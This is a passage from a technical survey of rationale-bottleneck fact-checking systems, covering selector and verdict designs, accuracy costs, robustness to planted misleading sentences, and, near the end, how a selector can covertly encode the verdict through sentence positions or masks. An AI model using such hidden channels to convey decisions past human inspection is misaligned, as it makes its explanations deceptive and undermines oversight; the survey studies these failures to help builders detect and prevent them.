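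VeriSci, the system that Wadden and colleagues published with SciFact, extends this to "not enough information". It retrieves the three abstracts whose words best match the claim. The selector takes the claim and one sentence from an abstract at a time, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It keeps every sentence that scores above a threshold, which the researchers tuned on the development set. The verdict model then takes the claim and all the selected sentences together as input. If the selector keeps nothing, the system automatically returns "not enough information".

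Training the components separately lets each use different data. VeriSci's selector worked best when trained on SciFact alone, scoring 72.1, compared with 69.7 when FEVER was added. But training the verdict model on FEVER first raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 81.9%. The researchers looked at 44 examples that the extra training had fixed. In 36 of them, the model trained only on SciFact had returned "not enough information", apparently because it had not learned general ways that a text can support or contradict a claim.

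Both verdict models train on evidence that people marked, but in use they receive whatever the selector picks, including its mistakes. FRESH avoids this problem because its verdict model trains on extracted rationales. A developer with marked evidence could do something similar by adding the selector's output to the verdict model's training data, with the label "not enough information" wherever the selector missed the evidence.

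VeriSci's training data has a subtler flaw. Abstracts labelled "not enough information" have no marked sentences, so Wadden and colleagues supplied the k sentences most similar to the claim, while for the other two verdicts they supplied the marked sentences. The selection method therefore differs by label, and the verdict model could learn to recognise it. Of SciFact's 1,645 marked rationales, 1,542 are a single sentence. If k is usually larger than the number of marked sentences, the amount of text alone would partly predict the verdict. Running the same selector on every training example would remove the difference.

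### One loss per sentence

Glockner and colleagues train one BERT model to both select sentences and predict the verdict. It reads the claim with each sentence separately, and once with no sentence. Each time, it outputs a logit, a raw score that can be any number, for each verdict. The highest logit serves as the model's confidence in that input.

Training then takes four steps:

1. Turn each input's logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total.
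2. Compute a separate loss lᵢ for each input, equal to −log of the probability given to the correct verdict.
3. Apply softmax to the confidences cᵢ of all the inputs, to get weights that add up to 1.
4. Minimise the weighted sum of the losses.

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · lᵢ

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the most confident input.

This example uses the claim that Joan Crawford has had four marriages, two sentences from her document, and made-up logits. The correct verdict is "supported", and τ is 1.

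| Input | Logits (supported, refuted) | Confidence | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Claim and "Crawford married four times." | 3, 0 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Claim and the sentence about her withdrawal from public life | 1, 0.8 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The weighted loss is 0.07 × 0.69 + 0.82 × 0.05 + 0.11 × 0.60, or about 0.15. The model did badly on two of the three inputs, but the loss stayed low because the model had little confidence in them. If the correct verdict had been "refuted", the same logits would have given a loss of 2.64, almost all of it from the sentence in which the model was confident. Training would then lower that sentence's "supported" logit. Over many examples, the model learns to be confident about sentences that lead to correct verdicts, without needing labels that identify those sentences.

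Raising τ to 2 spreads the weights to 0.17, 0.60 and 0.22 and increases the loss to 0.28. Lowering it to 0.5 puts 98% of the weight on the marriage sentence. A low temperature therefore commits the model to a sentence sooner, which is risky early in training, when its confidence is unreliable.

The weights have to add up to 1. If the loss multiplied each sentence's loss by its raw confidence, the model could make the total arbitrarily low by assigning large negative confidences, without learning anything about the verdict.

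At test time, the sentence that yields the most confident prediction becomes the rationale, and that prediction becomes the verdict. A single network both selects and judges, but the bottleneck holds because the pass that produces the verdict takes only the claim and one sentence as input. The other sentences affect the verdict only through the choice of which sentence to use.

The method can also use marked evidence, through a second loss that raises the correct verdict's logit for marked sentences and lowers the highest logit for all the others. On FEVER, adding this loss increased the rationale score from 79.7 to 91.9 and cut its standard deviation across training runs from 4.3 to 0.1. Without the marks, a fair number of unselected sentences had confidences close to the maximum, so some of the displayed sentences were probably selected by a very small margin.

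The main practical limit is memory, since all the sentences of a document have to be in the same training batch. To consider pairs, Glockner and colleagues encoded each sentence separately and merged the two representations by taking the larger value at each position. This takes little computation, but BERT never processes the two sentences together, so it can't use one to resolve a pronoun such as "she" in the other.

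### Two calls to a language model

A builder can also use a prompted language model for both components, with no training. The procedure has three parts:

1. In the first call, the model reads the claim and the document and returns quotations that bear on the claim.
2. Ordinary code checks that each quotation appears in the document and rejects any that don't.
3. In the second call, the model starts with an empty context, reads only the claim and the remaining quotations, and returns the verdict.

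The second prompt needs an empty context, because if it continues the first conversation, the model can still read the whole document. It also has to leave out the first call's comments and confidence estimates, since a remark such as "this clearly refutes the claim" would give away the verdict. The code should also put the quotations in document order, so that their order can't hint at the verdict.

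The check between the selector and the verdict model can be too lenient. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of how well language models back up clinical claims with quotations, accepts three kinds of match. The strictest requires every character to be the same. The second ignores differences in capital letters, spacing, quotation marks and similar details. The third allows an ellipsis if at least two fragments of ten or more characters appear in the source in the right order. Allowing an ellipsis is reasonable when checking whether a quotation is genuine, but it is dangerous in a bottleneck, because the ellipsis could hide a "not" from the verdict model.

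Looser matching is even worse, because it can accept a quotation that means the opposite of the source. *VERDI* (2026), a method for estimating how far to trust a language model's judgements, accepts a quotation if about 80% of its words match the source. "Crawford never married four times" would reach that threshold, since it shares four of its five words with the true sentence. The safest approach is to use the quotation only to find the matching sentence, then send the document's own sentence to the second call. Alternatively, the code can number the sentences and have the first call return only numbers, so that it can't misquote the document.

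The second prompt should also specify what to do when the quotations don't settle the claim. The verification prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) reserves "refuted" for evidence that contradicts the claim, and uses "insufficient" when the evidence doesn't mention it. The prompt includes three worked examples because, without this rule, a model tends to confuse evidence that doesn't mention something with evidence against it.

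Several recent systems follow parts of this design. The closest is probably *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), which verifies scientific claims. A retrieval system picks five sentences, and a language model with about 7 or 8 billion parameters reads them with the claim. The prompt also includes each sentence's relevance score and an instruction to use no outside knowledge. A strict bottleneck would leave out the scores because they are extra information from the selector, although a relevance score reveals less than a verdict score would.

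Other systems let the first call write as well as select. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), one call extracts and summarises the evidence, and the next gives a verdict based on the claim, its parts and that summary. A reader can inspect all the text the verdict depends on, but a summary can contain conclusions that aren't in the source, and code can't check it word for word against the source. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) does better by instructing the first model to extract only sentences or phrases that directly relate to the question, but this doesn't guarantee an exact copy.

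*VeriTrail* (2025) checks whether a language model's output is supported by its source material. It selects sentences in one prompt and reaches the verdict in another. Because the selected sentences may be ambiguous out of context, the second prompt gets either the full passage they came from or a summary written during selection. If the selector finds nothing, the system returns "Not Fully Supported" without a second prompt. For such a system, a faithful explanation shows the whole passage or summary, because the selected sentences alone would leave out text that the verdict model read.

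The code can also make the final decision using fixed rules, as in the work of Pavlíček and colleagues. These rules return "refuted" if the auditor has accepted at least one finding that contradicts the claim and none that supports it, and "supported" in the reverse case. This makes the last step transparent and moves the difficult judgement to the auditor.

A two-call system can satisfy every check and still give a useless explanation if its documents are fact-checks. The most relevant sentence in such an article is often the fact-checker's conclusion, such as "This claim is false", which passes because it is a genuine quotation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to remove every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict before the fact-checking model receives the article. In a two-call system, this step would belong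 before the first call.

### Systems that only resemble a bottleneck

Some systems display a rationale even though the component that issues the verdict receives the full input. One kind fits an explanation to an existing verdict model. Si, Zhu and Zhou (2023) introduced such a method, CURE, in *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification*, and Si, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Denoising Rationalization for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Multi-granular Explainer*.

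CURE starts with a trained verdict model f that reads the claim and all the evidence, and freezes its parameters. Two small networks, called explainers, then read f's internal representations. One produces a mask over words and the other a mask over sentences, and the rationale is the text that both masks keep. The main training term compares f's output on all the evidence E with its output on the rationale z:

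fidelity loss = ‖f(c, E) − f(c, z)‖

Further loss terms keep the rationale short, make the two masks agree, and push the sentence mask towards human-marked evidence. A low fidelity loss shows that f can produce nearly the same output from the rationale alone, but not that f relied on the rationale when it read all the evidence. If the evidence includes two sentences that are each enough for the verdict, as the Crawford document does, f may have used one while the explainers chose the other. Both papers call the method post hoc, meaning that it explains a verdict after the fact.

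The match is also only approximate. The frozen model gets 80.0% of verdicts right on HoVer, while the accuracy reported for CURE is 77.0%. If the first figure is for all the evidence and the second is for the rationale on the same claims, at least 3% of verdicts changed. Always returning the verdict for z would make this a real select-then-predict system, provided that the masks remove everything else from f's input. The explainers would then be the selector, and the lower figure would be the system's accuracy.

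Another kind gives the verdict model both the rationale and the full document:

y = g(c, D, z)

The rationale may help the model concentrate on the right passage, but the verdict can still depend on any sentence in D. A single prompt that asks for a verdict and supporting quotations has the same structure. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), for example, a language model reads a whole contract, decides whether it supports or contradicts a statement, and quotes its evidence word for word. The quotations may be accurate and useful, and a person can check them against the contract, but they don't limit which parts of the contract the model used to reach its verdict.

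*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compares quoting evidence before and after the verdict in GPT-4 and Gemini. The order may affect accuracy, but even when the quotations come first, the model still has the document in its context when it writes the verdict, so the verdict can depend on text it didn't quote.

The difference is harder to see when the full text enters only during training. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes a joint-training method called A2R, which feeds full-text information into the predictor to stop it from settling on poor rationales. A claim verifier trained this way must no longer receive that extra input when it issues real verdicts. A simple check is to save the rationale, delete the document and every representation computed from it, and rerun the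 last step. If the code can't produce a verdict without the deleted data, the system has no rationale bottleneck.

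## What the restriction costs in accuracy

A verdict model that reads only a rationale can be expected to make more mistakes than one that reads the whole document. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups measured the difference, mostly with BERT or models of similar size. Those models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures are outdated, but the results show fairly clearly which kinds of claim the restriction makes harder to verify.

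The table gives the main comparisons, with all scores out of 100. The measures differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row. A dash means the row has no figure for that column.

| Dataset and measure | Whole text | Rationale only, no marked evidence in training | Rationale only, marked evidence in training | Design and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, accuracy | 90.2 | – | 87.8 | Two separate BERT models, DeYoung and colleagues, 2019 |
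| FEVER, accuracy | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 | One sentence, Glockner and colleagues, 2020 |
| FEVER, weighted F1 | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 (a quarter of the claims marked) | Target selection rate, Paranjape and colleagues, 2020 |
| MultiRC, accuracy | 67.7 | 66.8 | 69.1 | One sentence, Glockner and colleagues, 2020 |
| MultiRC, macro-F1 | 68 | 67 | – | FRESH, Jain and colleagues, 2020 |
| MultiRC, macro-F1 | 68 | 64 | – | Sampled masks of Lei and colleagues, retrained by Jain and colleagues, 2020 |
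| Evidence Inference, macro-F1 | 73 | 68 | – | FRESH, Jain and colleagues, 2020 |
| Evidence Inference, macro-F1 | 73 | 53 | – | Sampled masks of Lei and colleagues, retrained by Jain and colleagues, 2020 |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 90.1 | 60.6 | 85.8 | One sentence, Glockner and colleagues, 2020 |
| Film reviews, macro-F1 | 95 | 94 | – | FRESH, Jain and colleagues, 2020 |
| SciFact, F1 | 72.5 | – | 70.9 | Two-part pipeline, *MultiVerS*, 2021 |

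### Claims that one sentence can settle

On FEVER, where nearly every claim needs just one sentence of evidence, the restriction need not lower accuracy. The one-sentence systems of Glockner and colleagues got 90.1% of verdicts right without marked evidence and 90.7% with it, while BERT got 90.2% from the whole document. These differences are within the variation between training runs. The earlier pipeline of DeYoung and colleagues also based each verdict on one sentence, but it got only 87.8% right. Its verdict model was never trained on the selector's mistakes, which may explain the lower accuracy.

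The systems differ much more in how often they got both the verdict and the evidence right. Without marked evidence, the one-sentence system did so for 72.2% of claims, and with it, 83.9%. The pipeline did so for 78.1%, more often than the one-sentence system without marked evidence, even though that system was more accurate. A builder who cares about the explanations could therefore pick the wrong system by looking at accuracy alone.

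On FEVER, Paranjape and colleagues' model scored 4.8 points lower than a model given the whole document when it was trained without marked evidence. Marking the evidence for a quarter of the training claims recovered 4.1 of those points. Poor selection seems to be the main cause of the loss, because a model trained and tested on human rationales scored 91.8, compared with 89.5 for the whole document. Models also scored higher with human rationales than with the whole text on MultiRC (76.6 to 66.8) and on film reviews (97.0 to 91.0).

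People usually mark evidence after they have settled on a verdict, so a model trained on their choices could learn cues unrelated to the sentences' meaning. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) avoided this problem in *What to Learn, and How* by training BERT on whole documents and then testing it on the human rationales alone. Its accuracy on MultiRC rose from 68.1% to 73.9%. Because the model had not trained on rationales, it could not have learned such cues from them, and the gain probably came from removing distracting text. On FEVER, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 89.4%, which suggests that FEVER documents contain little distracting text.

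In one of their MultiRC examples, a girl named Susan invites her five friends to a birthday party. The question is how many people Susan called, and the proposed answer is five. A system that had learned to select words without human annotations missed the word "five" and labeled the answer false. When given the human rationale, it labeled the answer true.

Automatic selectors rarely achieve this gain. When Carton and colleagues trained a selector on the human marks in the standard way, the system reached 67.0% accuracy on MultiRC, slightly less than BERT given the whole text. Their best systems reached 71.2% on MultiRC and 91.5% on FEVER, but those systems only label the selected words as important and leave the rest visible, so they have no rationale bottleneck.

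The same researchers also deliberately damaged the human rationales. On MultiRC, the model did better with the rationales than with the whole text until about 40% of the words in each rationale were deleted. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER, the model needed over 90% of the rationale to match its score on the whole text. It is therefore better for the selector to include a doubtful sentence than to leave it out.

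### Several steps, lost context and mixed evidence

The loss in accuracy is larger on Evidence Inference, a dataset of questions about how a treatment compared with an alternative in a clinical trial. Jain and colleagues used only the abstracts and let the rationale take up 10% of the text. The best version of FRESH scored 0.68, against 0.73 for the full abstract, while the system of Lei and colleagues scored 0.53. Both systems faced the same restriction, so most of the 20-point loss in Lei and colleagues' system comes from its training method. The 0.68 slightly overstates FRESH's performance, since it is the highest average among four versions, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.68, and single training runs of that version scored anywhere from 0.59 to 0.73.

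Accuracy can also drop sharply on short texts. In single sentences from film reviews, which average 17 words, a 20% rationale is only three or four words long. FRESH scored 0.81 on these sentences, compared with 0.90 when the full sentence was used.

Whether a sentence refutes a scientific claim can depend on the text around it. *MultiVerS* gives the example of the claim "Ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms" and an abstract containing the sentence "At this time, there is no supporting evidence to discourage the use of ibuprofen". That sentence refutes the claim only if the reader knows that the abstract is about COVID-19, which the sentence doesn't mention.

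MultiVerS compares its full-abstract system with a pipeline built from the same type of network, whose verdict model reads only the selected sentences. With all the training data, the pipeline scored 70.9 on SciFact, compared with 72.5 for the full-abstract system. It scored slightly higher than the full-abstract system on two sets of claims about COVID-19, with 78.4 to 77.6 on HealthVer and 77.6 to 77.3 on COVIDFact. On these averages, the restriction barely reduces accuracy.

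The averages hide two opposite effects. An annotator checked whether the marked sentences alone justified the verdict in 128 claim-abstract pairs from SciFact.

| Verdict model | 82 pairs whose evidence stands alone | 46 pairs whose evidence needs context |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on full abstracts | 84.5 | 72.7 |
| Trained and tested on selected sentences | 90.7 | 70.0 |
| Trained on full abstracts, tested on selected sentences | 68.7 | 23.1 |

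The restriction raised accuracy by about six points where the evidence made sense without context and lowered it by nearly three where it didn't. The second group had only 46 pairs, so the smaller difference could be chance, but the last row is hard to dismiss. The model trained on full abstracts found just 13% of the supported and refuted cases that needed context when it received only the selected sentences. It usually returned "not enough information", which is the right answer from those sentences alone. The pipeline found 61% of the same cases. It had apparently learned to reach a verdict from insufficient evidence, so part of its accuracy consists of correct verdicts shown beside sentences that don't justify them.

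A larger model can make up for the restriction. VerT5erini, a select-then-predict pipeline with 5.6 billion parameters, scored 81.7 on SciFact when it was given the right abstract, while MultiVerS scored 80.9 with 440 million. When the systems had to find the abstracts themselves, MultiVerS scored 72.5 and VerT5erini 68.2.

Another remedy is to add context to the selected sentences. In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite the sentences that cite a source in 13,106 articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so that each sentence makes sense alone. For example, "He took office in 2019" might become "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019". Rewriting the sentences improved retrieval by up to 30% in relative terms. Using the extracted evidence also raised verdict scores by 10 to 20 points over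 a baseline.

A builder who wants to keep the bottleneck has to check what the rewriting model adds. Sahitaj and colleagues measure whether each rewritten sentence implies the original. This catches facts that the model dropped or changed, but it can miss a wrong addition. If "he" had meant another president, the sentence about Zelenskyy would still imply that somebody took office in 2019.

Tasks outside FEVER can require far more evidence per claim. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) checks whether cited papers support the statements that cite them, and its annotators marked an average of 7.27 sentences per claim. Some of those sentences repeat each other, but a limit of one would clearly be too low, and the system allows ten.

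Mixed evidence caused the largest loss. On film reviews, the one-sentence system of Glockner and colleagues got 60.6% right when trained without marked evidence, compared with 90.1% for BERT reading the whole review and 50% for guessing. The researchers mainly blame the presence of evidence for both labels, though the small training set of 1,600 reviews and the length of the reviews also contributed. Training on marked evidence raised the score to 85.8% because it taught the system to find the sentence that gives the reviewer's overall opinion.

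On the same reviews, FRESH's score fell only from 0.95 to 0.94 with rationales that took up 30% of the text, so the restriction does not by itself explain the one-sentence system's poor accuracy. A news article that quotes both sides of a dispute probably resembles a film review more than a FEVER document, so a verifier for news needs either a longer rationale or a selector trained on marked evidence.

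Some errors have little to do with missing text. For the FEVER claim "Unforced labor is a reason for human trafficking", Paranjape and colleagues' system returned "supported" from a document that mentions forced labour. It probably matched "unforced" with "forced" despite the "un-". A model given the whole document could easily make the same mistake.

### When a small cost is a warning

On MultiRC, two systems that predict from a single sentence got 66.8% and 69.1% right, while BERT got 67.7% from the whole text. MultiRC questions need at least two sentences to answer, so the one-sentence systems should have done much worse than BERT. If one sentence really can't settle these questions, BERT must also have reached most of its correct answers without combining sentences.

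Glockner and colleagues ran three one-sentence models, trained without marked evidence, on the test set. They sorted the 4,848 examples by how many of the models got each one right and then tested BERT on each group.

| One-sentence models that were right | Examples | BERT with the whole text, macro-F1 | Word-overlap model, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2,314 | 93.3 | 69.7 |
| Two | 1,114 | 65.7 | 45.2 |
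| One | 779 | 43.9 | 37.5 |
| None | 641 | 11.8 | 28.8 |

BERT did very well on examples where one sentence was enough to get the right answer and failed on most of the others. Its score of 11.8 on the hardest group is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the same cues misled both kinds of model.

The last column shows what one of those cues might be. The word-overlap model picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question and the proposed answer, giving more weight to the answer. It then predicts true or false from two numbers, the sentence's overlap with the question and its overlap with the answer. It has no understanding of language, yet it scored higher on the easiest group than BERT did on the whole test set.

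Even the two-sentence system trained on marked evidence gave both a correct answer and complete evidence in only 7.1% of cases, although it got 67.7% of the answers right.

When the restriction barely lowers accuracy, there are at least two possible explanations. The selector may have kept everything that matters, as it often does on FEVER, or the full-text model may also have used little of the document. Comparing the two accuracy figures can't distinguish these cases.

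Another reason for caution is that the claim's wording alone often predicts the verdict. With the "not enough information" class removed, RoBERTa got 79.1% of FEVER verdicts right from the claim alone, so even a useless rationale could lower accuracy only so far. If the model of Paranjape and colleagues could also score about 79 from the claim alone, the document was adding roughly 10 points to its score, and the restricted system lost almost half of that benefit. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies used different models and measures. A builder can get a proper figure by training a claim-only baseline and reporting its score beside those of the full-document and restricted systems.

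### Misleading text planted in the document

A selector might also protect the verdict model by leaving out text planted to mislead it. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this by altering each claim and inserting the result at the start or end of the document. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they inserted "Jason Bourne was unmarried". The inserted sentence is about someone else, so the correct verdict stays the same.

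| System on FEVER | Accuracy on original documents | Accuracy with a planted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with the whole document | 90.7 | 77.9 |
| Target selection rate, no marked evidence | 87.8 | 82.6 |
| Target selection rate, with marked evidence | 90.2 | 81.4 |
| SPECTRA | 84.0 | 76.5 |

The systems with a target selection rate, which follow the design of Paranjape and colleagues, were less accurate than BERT at the start but more accurate at the end. SPECTRA, which chooses its rationale by solving an optimisation problem with a length limit, lost less accuracy than BERT but started so far behind that it still finished last. Random words and random Wikipedia sentences had little effect on any system's accuracy.

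The protection depends on the selector rejecting the planted sentence, which the selector often failed to do. When the planted sentence was at the start of the document, the selector trained without marked evidence picked it in 56% of cases. The system got 91.1% of verdicts right when the selector chose the human-marked evidence and rejected the planted sentence, but only 73.6% when it chose the planted sentence and missed the human-marked evidence.

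Training the selector on human-marked evidence made it more likely to pick the planted sentence, which it then did in 88% of cases. Perhaps this training makes the selector favor sentences that resemble the claim, as the planted sentences are designed to do.

On one dataset, the selector made the system more vulnerable to distracting text. Chen and colleagues inserted sentences about unrelated objects into hotel reviews that their systems judged for cleanliness. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.3% for BERT, which read the whole review, and from 94.0% to 59.3% for the target-rate system. When the inserted sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the selector picked the adjective 98.5% of the time. An inserted word also makes up a larger share of a short rationale than of a full review, which probably lowered accuracy further.

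The effect of a planted sentence also depends on its position. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, a planted sentence at the end of the passage lowered the target-rate system's F1 score from 77.1 to 72.1, and one at the beginning lowered it to 40.9.

Training the selector to reject two random Wikipedia sentences inserted into each training document made it much more robust to planted text. On FEVER, the selector trained without marked evidence picked the planted sentence in 9% of cases instead of 56%, and accuracy with planted text rose from 82.6% to 87.0%. Accuracy on the original documents barely changed, at 87.6%.

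None of this protects against a false statement added to the document about the person in the claim. If someone adds "Jennifer Lopez has never married", a good selector should pick that sentence, because it bears directly on the claim. The rationale would at least show the reader where the verdict came from.

### Claims from a new domain

The gap between the two designs grew when *MultiVerS* tested them without any training claims from the target dataset. Both had trained on FEVER and on scientific texts with automatically generated labels. The full-abstract system scored 46.7 on SciFact, and the pipeline scored 22.5. On HealthVer, the scores were 30.7 and 3.2. Training on 45 SciFact claims raised the SciFact scores to 63.3 and 53.0.

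Part of this gap comes from missing evidence labels rather than from the restriction. The pipeline has to be trained on claims whose evidence sentences are marked, but most of the scientific training claims had no marked evidence, so the researchers marked the sentences most similar to each claim. When they tried this method on the three target datasets, its top choice was human-marked evidence less than half the time. The full-abstract system could learn from the verdict labels alone. A builder working in a new field would still face much the same gap, because a new field usually has no marked evidence.

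Results for product and film reviews are more encouraging. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* trained models on one kind of review and tested them on another, in 12 combinations. The rationale model of Bastings and colleagues showed no statistically significant difference from a full-text model in nine combinations, and FRESH showed no such difference in five. The result for the Bastings model is less impressive because the full-text model it was compared with was an older recurrent network, usually weaker than BERT. Each model was also trained only five times, so the tests could have missed a real difference.

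A selector trained on one kind of text can pick the wrong words in another. After training on Yelp reviews, FRESH scored between 59.3 and 69.8 on sentences from film reviews, depending on how it measured the importance of words, while BERT scored 86.8 with the full sentence. In one sentence that called a film "painfully funny", the Yelp-trained model gave most weight to "behavior", a word more useful in a restaurant review, while models trained on film reviews focused on "funny". A verdict model that receives only "behavior" has little evidence for judging the sentence. FRESH did well in the other direction, scoring 88.1 on Yelp after training on film-review sentences, compared with 87.9 for the full-text model.

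### Language models as verifiers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly measured how the restriction affects the accuracy of the language models that builders now use as verifiers. That would require giving the same model the same claims twice, once with the whole source document and once with only the selected sentences. Recent experiments are similar but omit one of these two conditions or change the unit of text.

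The closest evidence is probably from *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports written by AI systems. Its verifier splits each source document into chunks of about 1,000 tokens, ranks them by similarity to the claim, and passes on the best ones in their original order. The chosen setting of two chunks cuts token use by more than 80% with equal or better accuracy. Two such chunks contain roughly 1,500 words, enough to preserve most of the context that a single sentence loses. The result therefore supports selecting passages but provides little evidence about rationales short enough to read at a glance.

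In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite risk, that extra text lowers accuracy. They gave five open models the annotated evidence for each claim, either alone or surrounded by filler from the Wikipedia article on llamas. On FEVEROUS, with only "supported" and "refuted" as possible verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B got 62% right from the claim alone and 82% with the evidence. When the evidence sat in the middle of about 2,000 tokens of text, accuracy fell to 63%. At about 16,000 tokens it was 52%, lower than with no evidence at all.

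Larger models lost less accuracy when filler was added. Llama-3.1-70B also got 82% with the evidence alone. With the evidence in the middle of the filler, it got 83% at 2,000 tokens and 71% at 8,000. Accuracy was generally higher with the evidence near the beginning or end of the prompt. The strongest current models may lose even less accuracy to filler.

Short rationales do better in these figures, but the comparison is somewhat biased against whole documents. Text about llamas can only distract, whereas the rest of a real source document may explain who "she" is or contain evidence that the annotators missed. The comparison also used perfect selection, which no automatic selector achieves.

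Perfect selection didn't help much with claims that need several reasoning steps. On HoVer, the annotated evidence raised Qwen3-32B's score from 64% to only 65%. The other four models gained between 2 and 10 points, and none scored above 65%. A full-text verifier might do no better on such claims, so a rationale-only system's low score doesn't prove that the restriction caused it.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* also doesn't measure how much accuracy the restriction loses. Its Llama, Qwen and Mistral models all receive the same five sentences for each scientific claim, which makes the models comparable but can't show what the missing text would have added. A builder can measure the loss with a fairly small test, by running the chosen model on a few hundred labelled claims with the whole document, with the rationale, and with no evidence. The sample should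 include plenty of claims that need several sentences and documents that contain evidence for both sides, because an average dominated by easy claims would hide most of the loss.

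## How the choice of evidence can carry the verdict

The selector receives both the claim and the whole document, so it can predict the verdict and encode it in its choice of rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a hidden "predict-select-predict" chain, because a decision that the reader can't inspect comes before the selection and prediction steps.

### A code made of positions

Suppose a document has ten sentences, and the selector can pass only one of them to the verdict model, which can detect the sentence's original position. During training, the two components could learn a code in which a sentence from positions 1 to 3 means "supported", one from positions 4 to 6 means "refuted", and one from positions 7 to 10 means "not enough information". For the claim that Joan Crawford has had four marriages, the selector might infer "supported" from the sentence at position 5, but pass along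 the sentence at position 1, which gives her profession. The verdict model would then return the right verdict from the sentence's position alone.

A choice among n options can carry at most log₂(n) bits of information. Choosing one of ten sentences can therefore carry about 3.3 bits, while signaling one of three verdicts takes only about 1.6. The selector could use the spare capacity to signal one of three levels of confidence as well, since three verdicts at three levels make nine messages. Or it could disguise the code by assigning three or four sentence positions to each verdict. It could then select whichever of the sentences in those positions looks most relevant, and a reader would have trouble noticing anything odd.

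If the selector may pick up to k of n sentences, the capacity is

bits = log₂( C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k) )

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i sentences from n. Up to two sentences out of ten gives 56 possible masks, or 5.8 bits. Strict limits on length therefore don't close this route, because a single sentence is already more than enough.

Many systems show the verdict model the mask. They blank out the unselected words and leave the selected ones in their original places, so the pattern of gaps is part of the input. *Learn from A Rationalist* (January 2026) still defines the rationale as the full-length input multiplied by the mask.

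### Ninety-six per cent accuracy from one pixel

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved that such a code can be the best possible solution to the training objective. Their Lemma 1 concerns systems that train the selector and predictor together, blank out unselected features, and add a penalty that grows with each selected feature. A feature is any unit the selector can pick, such as a word or a pixel. If the full input determines the label with certainty and there are at least as many features as labels, an optimal system selects at most one feature per example.

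The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. The selector reads the full input, so it can work out the label.
2. With D features, there are D + 1 masks that select at most one feature, including the empty mask. This is enough to give each of the K labels its own mask.
3. The predictor can learn which mask stands for which label and predict perfectly, whatever the selected feature contains.
4. A solution that selects more features can't predict any better and pays a larger penalty, so it scores worse.

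A task with three verdicts and ten sentences easily meets the condition on numbers. Evidence rarely determines a verdict with certainty, but another lemma in the paper extends the argument to uncertain verdicts by giving each set of label probabilities its own mask. The lemmas describe the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it.

Jethani and colleagues ran L2X, an existing jointly trained system, on images of handwritten digits and let it select one of 784 pixels. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. The pixel's location can explain this accuracy, because a choice among 784 positions can carry up to 9.6 bits and identifying one of ten digits takes 3.3. The pixel's brightness reveals too little about the digit to explain it. EVAL-X, an independently trained evaluator, got 11.4% right when given the same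 pixels, which is close to guessing.

The same thing happened with chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X reached 75.0%, but the independent evaluator got only 54.0% from the same selections. Two radiologists compared selections from four methods and, on average, ranked L2X's last.

### Predicting the decision from the mask alone

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for the same kind of information in text systems. They trained a classifier to predict a system's decision from its mask, without any of the words. The table gives the percentage of decisions the classifier predicted correctly, with a dash where they could not train a system successfully.

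| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (four news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (three outcomes) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |

The masks clearly contain information about the decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that nothing guarantees the predictor ignores this information, not that the predictor uses it.

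Even that may overstate how suspicious the masks are. A mask can predict a decision without any signalling by the selector if, for example, the evidence for one label tends to come near the start of a text. A full-length mask also shows how long the text is. In a related experiment on AGNews, a classifier given only the length of the full article and its counts of capital letters and certain punctuation marks predicted 41.4% of decisions. That is as many as could be predicted from the mask of Lei and colleagues' system, although no selector was involved. Chance is therefore too low a baseline for judging whether a selector is signalling.

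Evidence Inference is the dataset closest to claim verification, since each example pairs a question with a document. On this dataset, the mask from Lei and colleagues' system revealed almost nothing about the label, while predictions from the mask of FRESH, which trains its components separately, were 5.6 points above chance. FRESH selects words using a model that has already learned to predict the label, so it isn't surprising that its selections are related to the label. However, the verdict model has no access to the mask if it receives the extracted words without the gaps between them.

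### What hiding the position leaves

A builder can join the selected sentences and pass only their text to the verdict model, with no blanks, sentence numbers or original positions. This removes the position code and hides the length of the document. The selector can still encode the verdict by choosing a sentence for some property that the verdict model can recognise in the text.

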